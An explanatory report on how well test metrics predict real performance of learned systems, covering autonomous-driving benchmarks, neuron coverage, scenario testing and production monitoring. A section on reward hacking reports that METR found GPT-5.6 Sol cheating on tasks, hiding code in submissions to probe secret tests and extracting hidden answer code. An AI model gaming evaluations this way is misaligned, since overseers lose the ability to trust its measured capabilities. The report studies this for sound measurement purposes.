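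In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes on which other vehicles react. For eight systems with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90, but with so few systems the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. For seven systems scored by their distance from the human driver's path, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values in their table give about −0.14. A useful distance metric would have a correlation close to −1, because a smaller distance should go with better driving.

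SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came only fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously. Driving slightly slowly for four seconds barely lowers a NAVSIM score, but over a whole route the same habit may make a car miss a green light, fall behind schedule and eventually run out of time. Progress alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. Collisions still matter, but all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, so this measure could hardly distinguish them.

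Aich and colleagues also tried the NAVSIM score on their 82 variants, where it correlated less strongly with driving performance than their own metric did. The studies used different systems and routes, so a metric that ranks one group of systems well may not rank another well.

Closed-loop scores are imperfect too. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that they depend on the simulator's physics, chance events and the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same system at about five points out of 100. A system called Hydra-NeXt scored 66 under one set of Bench2Drive rules and 74 under another, mainly because the two sets treat slow driving differently. Some of the disagreement between recorded-data and closed-loop tests therefore comes from noise or scoring rules, and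 even a perfect recorded-data metric could not have a correlation of 1 with closed-loop scores.

### Mistakes with unequal consequences

An average score can also hide which mistakes a system makes. Suppose a test of object detectors contains 950 distant road signs and 50 pedestrians near the car's path. Detector A misses 40 signs and no pedestrians, so its accuracy is 96%. Detector B misses 10 signs and 20 pedestrians, so it scores higher, at 97%, despite missing 40% of the pedestrians.

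Testers can give each object a weight. If a pedestrian counts 100 times as much as a distant sign, A's weighted accuracy is 99.3% and B's is 66.2%. The ranking now makes sense, but the testers chose the figure of 100. A parked car might need a high weight on a narrow street and almost none on the far side of a wide road.

Testers can also calculate a mistake's weight from its effect on planning. They run the planner twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the detector's list, and measure how much the plan changes. If the detector misses a distant sign, the plan may not change, so the mistake gets a weight of zero. Suppose instead that the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the detector misses a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead. With her on the list, the planner might stop the car in three seconds and 15 metres. Without her, the car would travel 30 metres in that time, so the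 two plans end 15 metres apart. Kaul and colleagues use similar reasoning when they measure how hard a car would have had to brake for a missed object.

The result depends on the planner. If a planner wrongly ignores pedestrians on the pavement, it produces the same plan whether or not the detector sees them, so the test gives those misses no weight. Distance between plans is also a poor measure of danger, since a harmless lane change might move the path by three metres, while a shift of half a metre could be the difference between missing a cyclist and hitting one. Testers need to check this metric, like any other, against closed-loop results. Codevilla and colleagues found that weighting steering errors by speed did not improve the correlation with completed trips, although they had good reason to expect errors to matter more at higher speeds.

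A simpler remedy is to report important cases separately. Codevilla and colleagues did this with three networks that had to predict, from dashboard videos of real roads, whether the driver would go straight, stop, turn left or turn right. The weakest network was right 78% of the time and the strongest 83%, but on turns they were right only 32% and 51% of the time. The overall accuracy hid how much the networks differed on turns and how often even the strongest got them wrong.

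An unweighted score can still be useful. Aich and colleagues cite research by Schreier and others in which a standard detection score tracked closed-loop driving performance better than other measures computed from recorded data did. If detectors that miss fewer signs generally also miss fewer pedestrians, an unweighted score may rank them correctly. The ranking is less reliable when detectors make different kinds of mistakes, as A and B do.

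### When a yes-or-no answer is not enough

Porter and colleagues argue that the usual method of counting errors is too crude for many military tasks. It assumes that something is either present or absent and that the system either reports it or does not. That works for a radar detecting an aircraft, but in other tasks categories can overlap, form hierarchies or apply to some degree.

In their example of a hierarchy, a Persian cat is also a cat, a mammal and an animal. A system that calls it a mammal is correct, but perhaps not precise enough. Likewise, a truck avoiding a tank on the road only has to recognise a large vehicle, while a weapon would have to identify the kind of tank and whose it is. A label that is good enough for the truck could be a serious error for the weapon.

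Testers could give partial credit for a label that is correct but too general, and score attributes such as type and allegiance separately. Porter and colleagues mention general recognition theory, which extends the usual yes-or-no analysis to several attributes at once. They say such methods are less well researched and less widely known, and they want the defence community to work together to develop them. Otherwise each programme will have to decide for itself how precise its labels must be and how heavily to penalise each mistake.

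The same error can also matter more or less depending on how a system is used. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) describes software that detects vehicles in overhead images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms could overwhelm people who must decide quickly. During long-term surveillance, analysts have more time to check alarms, and a missed vehicle may be the greater concern.

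Suppose such a system examines 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a vehicle of interest. The testers can choose between two alarm thresholds.

| Threshold | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 99 | 98.8% |
| Low | 5 | 990 | 90.1% |

The high threshold has much better accuracy because nearly all the images are empty. Lowering it adds 891 false alarms and finds 15 more vehicles. The low threshold is therefore the better choice if missing a vehicle is worse than about 60 false alarms. That may be true for surveillance but not for reconnaissance, and nobody can tell from the accuracy which threshold suits a given use.

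### When the score becomes the goal

A metric may also stop working because people use it to make decisions, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Porter and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones pass a test. A good system is then nine times as likely to pass as a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 9), so if half of all systems are good, 90% of those that pass are good. Now suppose developers learn what the test contains and tune their systems to it, so that 80% of the bad ones pass the same test. More systems pass than before, but the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and only 53% of those that pass are good.

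Learned systems are especially prone to improving a metric without achieving the goal behind it, because training consists of improving a number. Turri and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which wanted to help people connect and measured this by the time they spent on the platform and the posts they interacted with. Its algorithm learned to show people posts that made them upset or angry, which may have improved the numbers but did not make people better connected.

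A driving score can have the same problem without anyone intending to cheat. Aich and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhiqi Li and others with a driving network that had no camera images, so it could not stop for a pedestrian. It used only information about the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, yet it matched leading systems in a test on recorded driving data. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network that continues what the car was already doing will usually stay close to what the human driver did.

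Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure each part of a task in more than one way, withhold the exact scoring criteria from developers, vary the test locations and conditions, and judge whether the system accomplished the mission as a whole. These measures make it harder to tune a system to a particular test, although secret criteria also make it harder for developers to find out why their system failed.

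Even when the scoring rules are hidden from developers, AI agents may find them during the test, because they can run programs, inspect files and submit work repeatedly. Reward hacking is the general term for getting a high score or reward by exploiting flaws in how people measure success, without doing what they wanted.

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). Its usual metric is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it estimates a model would succeed half the time. METR bases this estimate on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

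GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

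The result depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two properly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 50% if they exclude the cheating attempts, which leaves only four tasks.

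Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated assumes something about what it would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures is sensible if the question is whether the model did the work, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved some tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as solving the problem. Excluding them is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it could not. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so the middle estimate has a wide interval.

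METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest depends on whether METR detected all the cheating, since an undetected case counts as a success. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also believes the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different estimates.

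The choice of scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. The article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, from the news site Transformer, notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were probably not much beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI provided. These grounds are reasonable, but they make the conclusion less independent of OpenAI than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

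### When the answer key is wrong

A score can also mislead because the test oracle is faulty. Many coding benchmarks give a model a description of a bug and then run hidden tests on its repair. If those tests require a function name that the description doesn't mention, a repair that fixes the bug but uses a different name will fail. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the oracle is incomplete because it rejects some correct work.

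If ten tasks out of 100 have a fault like this, a model that solves every task as described will score about 90. A model that scores 98 has probably used information that the task descriptions don't contain, perhaps from original repairs in its training data or from the hidden tests. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect cheating or memorisation instead of greater skill.

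Hidden tests can also be too lenient. A test that checks only one input may accept a repair that works for nothing else. Auditors who examine only the tasks that models fail will find tests that reject good work, but they also need to check a sample of passes to find tests that accept bad work. Even a good audit corrects only the grading, so it cannot establish whether a model that repairs small, well-described bugs would do equally well on a large project with vague instructions.

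### What recorded-data tests are good for

Recorded-data tests have practical advantages over closed-loop tests. In the 2021 study of steering networks, simulating a single scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer. A network can process stored images much faster, and with the same settings it should give the same result each time, so developers can detect small changes that noise would hide in a closed-loop test. The images can also come from real roads, which matters because networks may respond differently to simulated images. In the same study, average steering errors on simulated and matching real images were within 2.5° of each other in about 96% of cases for the Autumn network, but only 66% for Chauffeur.

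For some systems, a test on recorded data may be enough. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* gives the example of a network that only warns the driver. Its outputs do not steer the car, so its errors do not accumulate. The same would apply to a program that sorts stored photographs. But a warning system may still create feedback through the driver, who might brake suddenly after a false alarm or start to ignore the warnings.

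When a system's outputs affect what happens next, recorded data are more useful for comparing similar versions than for comparing unrelated designs. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research finding that, within one family of networks, closed-loop failures fell predictably as error on recorded data fell, but that this relationship did not hold across different designs. A developer who has measured the relationship for one design can use recorded data to choose between new versions of it and repeat the closed-loop comparison after a major change.

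The choice of metric also affects how well a score on recorded data predicts driving. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks in 12 groups of two to four. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in ten groups, and the network with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in six. Random choice would have been right in about four. The recordings should also include recoveries from mistakes, and testers should report results for rare but important situations separately. If developers have repeatedly tuned their system to the same recordings, the testers need new ones.

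Even then, recorded data is safer for rejecting systems than for approving them. In the 2021 comparison, only two of the runs that failed on recorded data passed in the closed loop. But most of the runs that failed in the closed loop had passed on recorded data, and the researchers could find those failures only by letting the networks steer.

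## Does test coverage mean anything for a learned system?

Testers have to decide when they have tested enough, whether they use recorded data or let a system act. For conventional software, they often measure coverage, the share of a defined set, such as lines of code, that the tests have exercised. Researchers have adapted coverage to neural networks by counting the neurons that tests activate, and to vehicles by counting the driving situations that tests include. In each case, a gap in coverage is useful only if it helps testers find behaviour they have not yet seen.

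### Statements, branches and conditions

Suppose a program sets a truck's speed limit to 70 km/h, then lowers it to 50 if the road is wet or it is dark. Programmers can measure how thoroughly their tests exercise this rule in several ways:

- Statement coverage is the share of instructions that run. A single test on a wet road in daylight runs all of them.
- Branch coverage also requires a test in which the program skips the reduction, such as one on a dry road in daylight.
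- Condition coverage requires "wet" and "dark" each to be true in one test and false in another. Wet daylight and dry darkness would do, although the program lowers the limit both times and so never takes the other branch.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition changes the decision by itself. Dry daylight, wet daylight and dry darkness are enough here.

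Finding an unexecuted branch is useful because a programmer can read the condition that guards it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a bug that appears for only one input value. If that value is a 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it. But a coverage tool would show after the first few tests that one branch had never run, and the programmer could read the value from the condition and test it.

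High coverage is weaker evidence, as the routine that doubled its input instead of squaring it showed. Even for ordinary code, coverage may not correlate with the number of defects that tests find, according to research cited by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*

### Counting neurons instead of lines

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes its output to the next layer. Training changes the weights but not the code. A network with random weights therefore runs the same lines of code as a well-trained one of the same design.

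For most of the systems they tested, Pei and colleagues found that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. They proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input ÷ all neurons

The single input that ran all the code gave a neuron coverage of less than 10%.

Pei and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with neurons that respond to recognisable features. The version below has four such neurons and a threshold of 0.5. The numbers are invented.

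| Test picture | "Red" | "Wheel" | "Nose" | "Eye" | Network's answer | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Car (correct) | 50% |
| Face | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Face (correct) | 100% |
| Clown with a red nose | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Car (wrong) | 100% |

Pei and colleagues use a picture of a red-nosed clown to illustrate what ordinary tests miss. The clown is unusual because the "red" and "nose" neurons respond together, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. The first two pictures in the example already reach full coverage with correct answers, so adding the clown doesn't raise the score, even though it exposes a failure.

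Testers could count pairs of neurons, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a family of measures, based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), that counts only pairs in adjacent layers. One of these measures checks whether a change in the sign of one neuron's output can by itself change the sign of a neuron's output in the next layer.

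Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so two developers can run the same tests and report very different figures. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary test images on eight networks and found that it averaged 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75.

Pei and colleagues combined coverage with a comparison between networks. Their program took several networks trained for the same task and altered an input step by step until the networks disagreed, while trying to activate unused neurons. The disagreement served as the test oracle, since at least one network was probably wrong. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one error, the steering network DAVE-2 correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

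The search found these errors, but that doesn't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults reported for such methods probably came from searching for inputs that fool the network. In its preliminary experiments, misleading inputs appeared throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural examples were sparse.

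### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by deliberately raising coverage. They altered sets of 100 images with adversarial attacks, small changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. They added a second goal to the attack that rewarded spreading activity more evenly across the neurons. They varied the weight on this goal to produce 2,095 test sets for six image classifiers and two steering networks.

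An altered image counted as a defect found if the network got it wrong. Two types of attack, eight networks and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations between coverage and the share of defects found. Only two were both strong and positive, 33 were negative, and eight had no value. The coefficients ranged from −0.83 to +0.76. Networks with similar designs gave different results, so a developer could not assume that a correlation found for one network would hold for another.

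Higher coverage also tended to make images look less natural. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and only one was strong and positive. Higher coverage also pushed the altered images towards classes that normally activate more neurons. *NCCR* (2025) likewise reports that images of the same class activate very similar neurons, and concludes that blindly raising coverage is unreasonable.

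The experiment is better evidence against using coverage as a goal than against measuring it. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the coverage goal and 35% of the time when it had the greatest weight. Some of that drop may be because the program had to pursue two goals at once. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation, not that neuron coverage is useless.

Other researchers asked whether coverage-driven tests help developers build better networks. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated images with a coverage-driven program and retrained networks on them. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan's team found that quality did not rise with coverage, and that the program was less effective than a standard adversarial attack.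 *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reached the conclusion stated in its title.

### Finer measures and surprise

Researchers had proposed more detailed measures before these criticisms appeared. *DeepGauge* (2018) divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into *k* sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and *k* is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five sections, or 60%. Another measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the training range, such as 12. Ordinary neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would treat all four outputs alike because they all exceed the threshold.

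Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo took a different approach in 2019 with surprise adequacy, which measures how much a network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data. One version estimates how likely the activity would be among the training examples. Another uses distances:

surprise = distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class ÷ distance from that example to the nearest one of another class

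Suppose the network labels a test picture "car". In this space, the picture is 2 units from the nearest training picture of a car, which is 4 units from the nearest training picture of a face. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second, or 0.5. If the test picture were 8 units from that car, the surprise would be 2, which suggests that the training data contained little like it. The same kind of score can warn of unfamiliar inputs when the system is in operation.

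Surprise has no natural maximum, so it can't be expressed directly as a percentage. Surprise coverage therefore sets lower and upper limits, divides the range into buckets, and measures the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With limits of 0 and 2 and ten equal buckets, tests scoring 0.1, 0.15, 0.5 and 1.3 fill three buckets, so coverage is 30%. This encourages testers to include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but even 100% coverage doesn't show whether the network's answers were right.

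*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed neural coverage (NLC) for deep neural networks (DNNs). NLC measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together, without using a threshold. The paper reports a strong positive correlation between NLC and a test set's ability to reveal faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the measure and the evidence. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped to invent surprise adequacy, a competing method, but readers can check their main objection by hand. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so more testing has lowered the score.

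Neural coverage avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. For example, running +10 and −10 before +5 and −5 gives a final score of 100, while the reverse order gives 25 and then 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. Neural coverage also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

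The evidence for test coverage depended on assumptions about which test sets were better. One was that ordinary images should reveal more faults than images altered slightly without changing the network's answer. Kim and colleagues tried both on 101 mutants, which are copies of the network deliberately damaged for mutation analysis. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumption doesn't always hold.

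In coverage's favour, Kim and colleagues also point out that it should not always rise with the number of faults found, because a test set containing only strange cases may find many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested. Most studies have used adversarial images as their only faults, and Kim and colleagues want tests on a wider variety, including real developer mistakes.

A weak correlation with faults therefore does not settle whether coverage is meaningful for a learned system. The bigger problem is that an inactive neuron seldom helps testers decide what to test next the way an unexecuted branch helps a programmer. The neuron has no readable condition attached to it, and a search program that activates it may do so with an image that no camera would ever record.

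### Maps of whole-vehicle tests

Testers often have no access to a vehicle's neural networks. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, proposed measures that need only a description of each test scenario and its result. Their program looks for the features, such as speed, distance or the number of turns, that best separate failed tests from successful ones. It then places every scenario on a two-dimensional map, with similar scenarios close together, and calculates three quantities:

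- the area that all the tests occupy
- the area where failed tests outnumber successful ones
- the area of all the tests as a percentage of the area that possible scenarios could occupy.

The study used two existing collections of simulated tests. One had 28,964 scenarios for Apollo 5.0, an automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, where collisions and unsafe distances counted as failures. The other had 5,639 scenarios for a lane-keeping system, where leaving the lane counted as a failure. About 45% of the scenarios in each collection were failures.

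Neelofar and Aleti drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from these and varied the share of failures in each from 5% to 75%. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of failures in a sample. They give the coefficients only on their charts and summarise them in words.

| Measure | Correlation with number of failures |
|---|---|
| Area where failures dominate | very high, statistically significant |
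| Percentage of the possible area | moderate, not significant |
| Area of all tests | very low |

The abstract reports a strong correlation for the measures in general, but only the first result supports it, and that measure is calculated from the failures. A sample with 5% failures contains 125 failed scenarios, while one with 75% contains 1,875. The larger set will usually cover more of the map. Where failed and successful tests overlap, the measure includes an area only if failures outnumber successes, and the larger set will also do that in more places. Much of the correlation is therefore built into the measure, which testers can calculate only after they know which tests failed.

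The two measures of how widely the tests range, which are closer to the usual meaning of coverage, did not correlate reliably with failures. Existing measures of variety were no more reliable. Shannon's diversity index, for example, correlated positively with failures in the first collection and negatively in the second.

The map can still help testers find gaps. If failures cluster on sharp bends at high speed, an empty patch nearby is a good place for the next test. But Neelofar and Aleti set the map's outer boundary at the highest and lowest values already in the collection, so if no test goes above 80 km/h, the map doesn't show a gap at 100 km/h.

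A later paper, *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles Safety Testing* (2026), uses the same mapping method for a different purpose. It counts how often a car leaves its lane, then trains models on the mapped features to predict the results of new tests without simulating them. Accurate predictions would save computing time but would not confirm that a larger area means better testing.

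### Combinations of conditions

Testers can also measure coverage of a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to work. The Department of Defense's list of about 25 factors, with three levels each, gives 847 billion combinations, so a million tests would cover about 0.0001% of them.

Combinatorial testing aims to include every pair of values, such as fog with a wet road, in at least one test, rather than testing every full combination. Twenty-five factors with three values each form 300 pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 2,700. Each test includes 300 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Covering every set of three values is harder, because there are 62,100.

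This method works well if most failures depend on only two or three factors. A set of tests that covers every pair of factors may miss a failure that needs fog, a wet road, a low sun and a pale trailer together. Testers must also list the right factors, which can be difficult, as the cliff-road example showed.

One way around the second problem is to derive the factors from the data. Kim and colleagues describe a method in which a second network learns the main ways images vary, and testers then count combinations of those learned features. They report that the method's scores correlate strongly with fault detection. However, a network can learn only the kinds of variation its images contain.

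Random driving leaves gaps too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that the ten built-in maps of the simulator CARLA have only two roundabouts between them. A car could drive a long distance on random routes and rarely meet one. They recommend classifying road layouts before choosing tests for each type.

### What a passed scenario proves

Li and colleagues argue that a test method needs more than wide coverage. It should be effective, finding defects quickly, comprehensively and with few resources. It should also be valid, so that a system doesn't fail because of something it could not have avoided or pass by luck. They argue that most existing methods fall short.

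Unfair failures are common when a program controls the surrounding traffic and is designed to cause accidents. In a manual review of 192 accidents from one such program, AV-Fuzzer, the other vehicles were at fault in 151. Another program generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents, but only four accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes that should not have mattered to the car. Neelofar and Aleti's count of failures could be inflated in the same way, because one defect may cause many of the failed scenarios.

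A car can pass a test by luck when it doesn't have to react. Suppose a car travelling at 6 m/s is 30 metres from a junction where it must merge into a priority road. It would arrive in five seconds, or four if it accelerated. Another vehicle is approaching on the priority road at 15 m/s.

| Distance of other vehicle from the junction | What the car can do |
|---|---|
| Under 60 m | It must wait |
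| 60 to 75 m | It can go first if it accelerates |
| Over 75 m | It can go first without changing speed |

In the last case, even a car that ignored all other traffic would pass. Li and colleagues call such a scenario irrelevant. It may fill a gap in a coverage table, but a pass is almost no evidence of whether the car noticed the other vehicle. The most informative tests are near 60 metres, where the car has just enough time to go first. A real calculation would also allow for the vehicles' lengths and the car's ability to stop behind any traffic beyond the junction.

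Li and colleagues define two properties that testers need in order to generalise from one successful test to similar ones. A system is rational if passing a hard test implies passing easier ones of the same kind, so a car that merges safely at 60 metres will also manage at 70. A system has determinacy if, when it completes a manoeuvre, it would finish it in the same way if the test began partway through. The non-smooth responses of learned systems give good reason to doubt that they have either property.

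Li and colleagues tested the first property on eight automated driving systems in simulation. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning, and four were end-to-end AI systems. The tests involved merging, changing lanes and crossing two types of junction. They used each car's acceleration and braking to estimate the hardest case it could handle, then varied the positions of the other vehicles around it.

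All eight systems sometimes went ahead when they should have waited. The highest rate was 71.5% of tests, for one system at junctions with yield signs. Five systems also failed tests that were easier than ones they had passed, including all four AI systems but only one modular system, Apollo. These irrational failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the situations where they occurred. Apollo was also needlessly cautious in 12.7% of merging tests.

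In one example, the AI system LMDrive successfully merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the junction. When the testers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference, because LMDrive could merge ahead of the first.

The results do not show that the other three systems were rational. Autoware, for instance, made no progress in any of the lane-change tests, so it had no successes to compare with easier cases. All eight systems are also open, and commercial fleets may behave differently. But if even a few per cent of easier tests fail after a harder one succeeds, testers cannot safely skip the easier ones. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design for rationality and determinacy from the start, because current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees for systems that lack these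 properties.

### Aircraft software

Aviation has long depended on structural coverage. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical programs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that measures a neural version of MC/DC and five other types of coverage. The researchers tried it on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground. But a high score on the neural version would not mean the same thing as a high score on conventional MC/DC, because the neural conditions are patterns of neuron activity instead of requirements written by an engineer.

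The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a different approach, called learning assurance, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers define the conditions in which the learned component will operate and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. They keep the final test data separate from the training data, and provide evidence that the model works on new inputs and remains stable when inputs change slightly. This applies the coverage requirement to the data instead of the code, so developers still have to work out which conditions matter.

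## What can be monitored in operation when the right answer is unknown?

Developers have the correct answers for their test data, but not for the inputs a system receives in use. Operators still have to notice when the system starts to fail, so they record quantities they can measure without the correct answers and hope that these change when accuracy does.

### Prompt, valid and wrong

Teams that run online services usually monitor response time, availability (the share of time the service responds at all) and error codes, such as the 500 a web server returns when a program crashes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, adds throughput and computing resource use.

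These signals help detect crashes and overload, but are much less useful for detecting wrong answers. Suppose a bank's model scores card payments for fraud, and another team starts supplying the amounts in cents instead of euros. The model reads a €40 grocery bill as €4,000 and blocks it. Engineers call this a silent failure because every request still gets a valid response, with a success code, within 50 milliseconds.

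Health signals sometimes reveal such a fault indirectly. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with teams that run learned models. One team saw its model's throughput drop sharply and discovered that an input from another system was arriving empty. Another team's filter wrongly excluded a quarter of its data for a few months before anyone noticed.

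### Answers that arrive late or never

A bank may need years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those 700 default. The bank knows that about 4% of the approvals were mistakes, but the number of mistaken refusals could be anywhere from 0 to 300.

One remedy is to ignore the model's recommendations for a small random group. If the bank lends to 30 of the refused applicants and 12 repay, it can estimate that 40% of refusals are mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 59%. It will also have made 18 bad loans. Two of the teams in Leest and colleagues' study did something similar by leaving a share of their traffic untouched. Others could not, because of regulations or the risk to the business. One team asked affected customers whether its interventions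 had been appropriate.

Teams often lack correct answers while a system runs, so they use changes in its inputs and predictions as proxies for accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review of 136 papers by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025).

### Changes in the inputs

Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, while concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers. A drift test compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch, often the training data, and measures how far apart they are. For one yes-or-no input, the distance can be the change in the share of "yes" values. For a number such as income, the test might compare histograms of the two batches.

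The next table shows why that distance is a poor guide to accuracy, using a hypothetical loan model whose applicants are either employees or self-employed.

| Situation | Self-employed share | Accuracy for employees | Accuracy for the self-employed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| More self-employed people apply | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A recession hits the self-employed | 20% | 90% | 50% | 82% |

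When more self-employed people apply, the inputs drift by 30 percentage points but accuracy stays the same. In the recession, the same kinds of people apply as before but more of them default, so accuracy falls and the drift test detects no change. The test is useful when inputs shift towards cases the model handles badly. For example, if the model had been 70% accurate for self-employed applicants from the start, the increase in their share would have lowered overall accuracy from 86% to 80%.

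Drift tests can also be too sensitive when samples are large. With a million applications, a rise in the self-employed share from 20% to 20.2% is a change of five standard errors, which is strong statistical evidence of a shift that hardly matters. With 1,000 applications, even a rise to 22% could easily be chance.

Teams can instead test the model's predictions for drift, which summarises all the inputs in one number. One team in Leest and colleagues' study expects about 5% of cases to be positive, so a jump to 20% means something has gone wrong with either the population or the model. But this test would also miss the recession, because a fixed model that receives the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of predictions, no matter how many of them are now wrong. Confidence, disagreement, unfamiliarity and anything else that operators calculate from the inputs and a fixed set of models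 have the same limitation. Operators can detect concept drift with unchanged inputs only when some correct answers arrive.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give each possible answer a score, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. The highest score is the model's confidence in its answer. Operators can send low-confidence cases to a person, or average the confidence over a day's predictions to estimate accuracy.

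The estimate is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its answers are correct as often as its confidence implies. To measure this, testers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × |confidence − accuracy|)

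Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, a gap of 20 points. It makes another 300 at 60% confidence and gets 180 right, a gap of zero. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions, which is 5 points.

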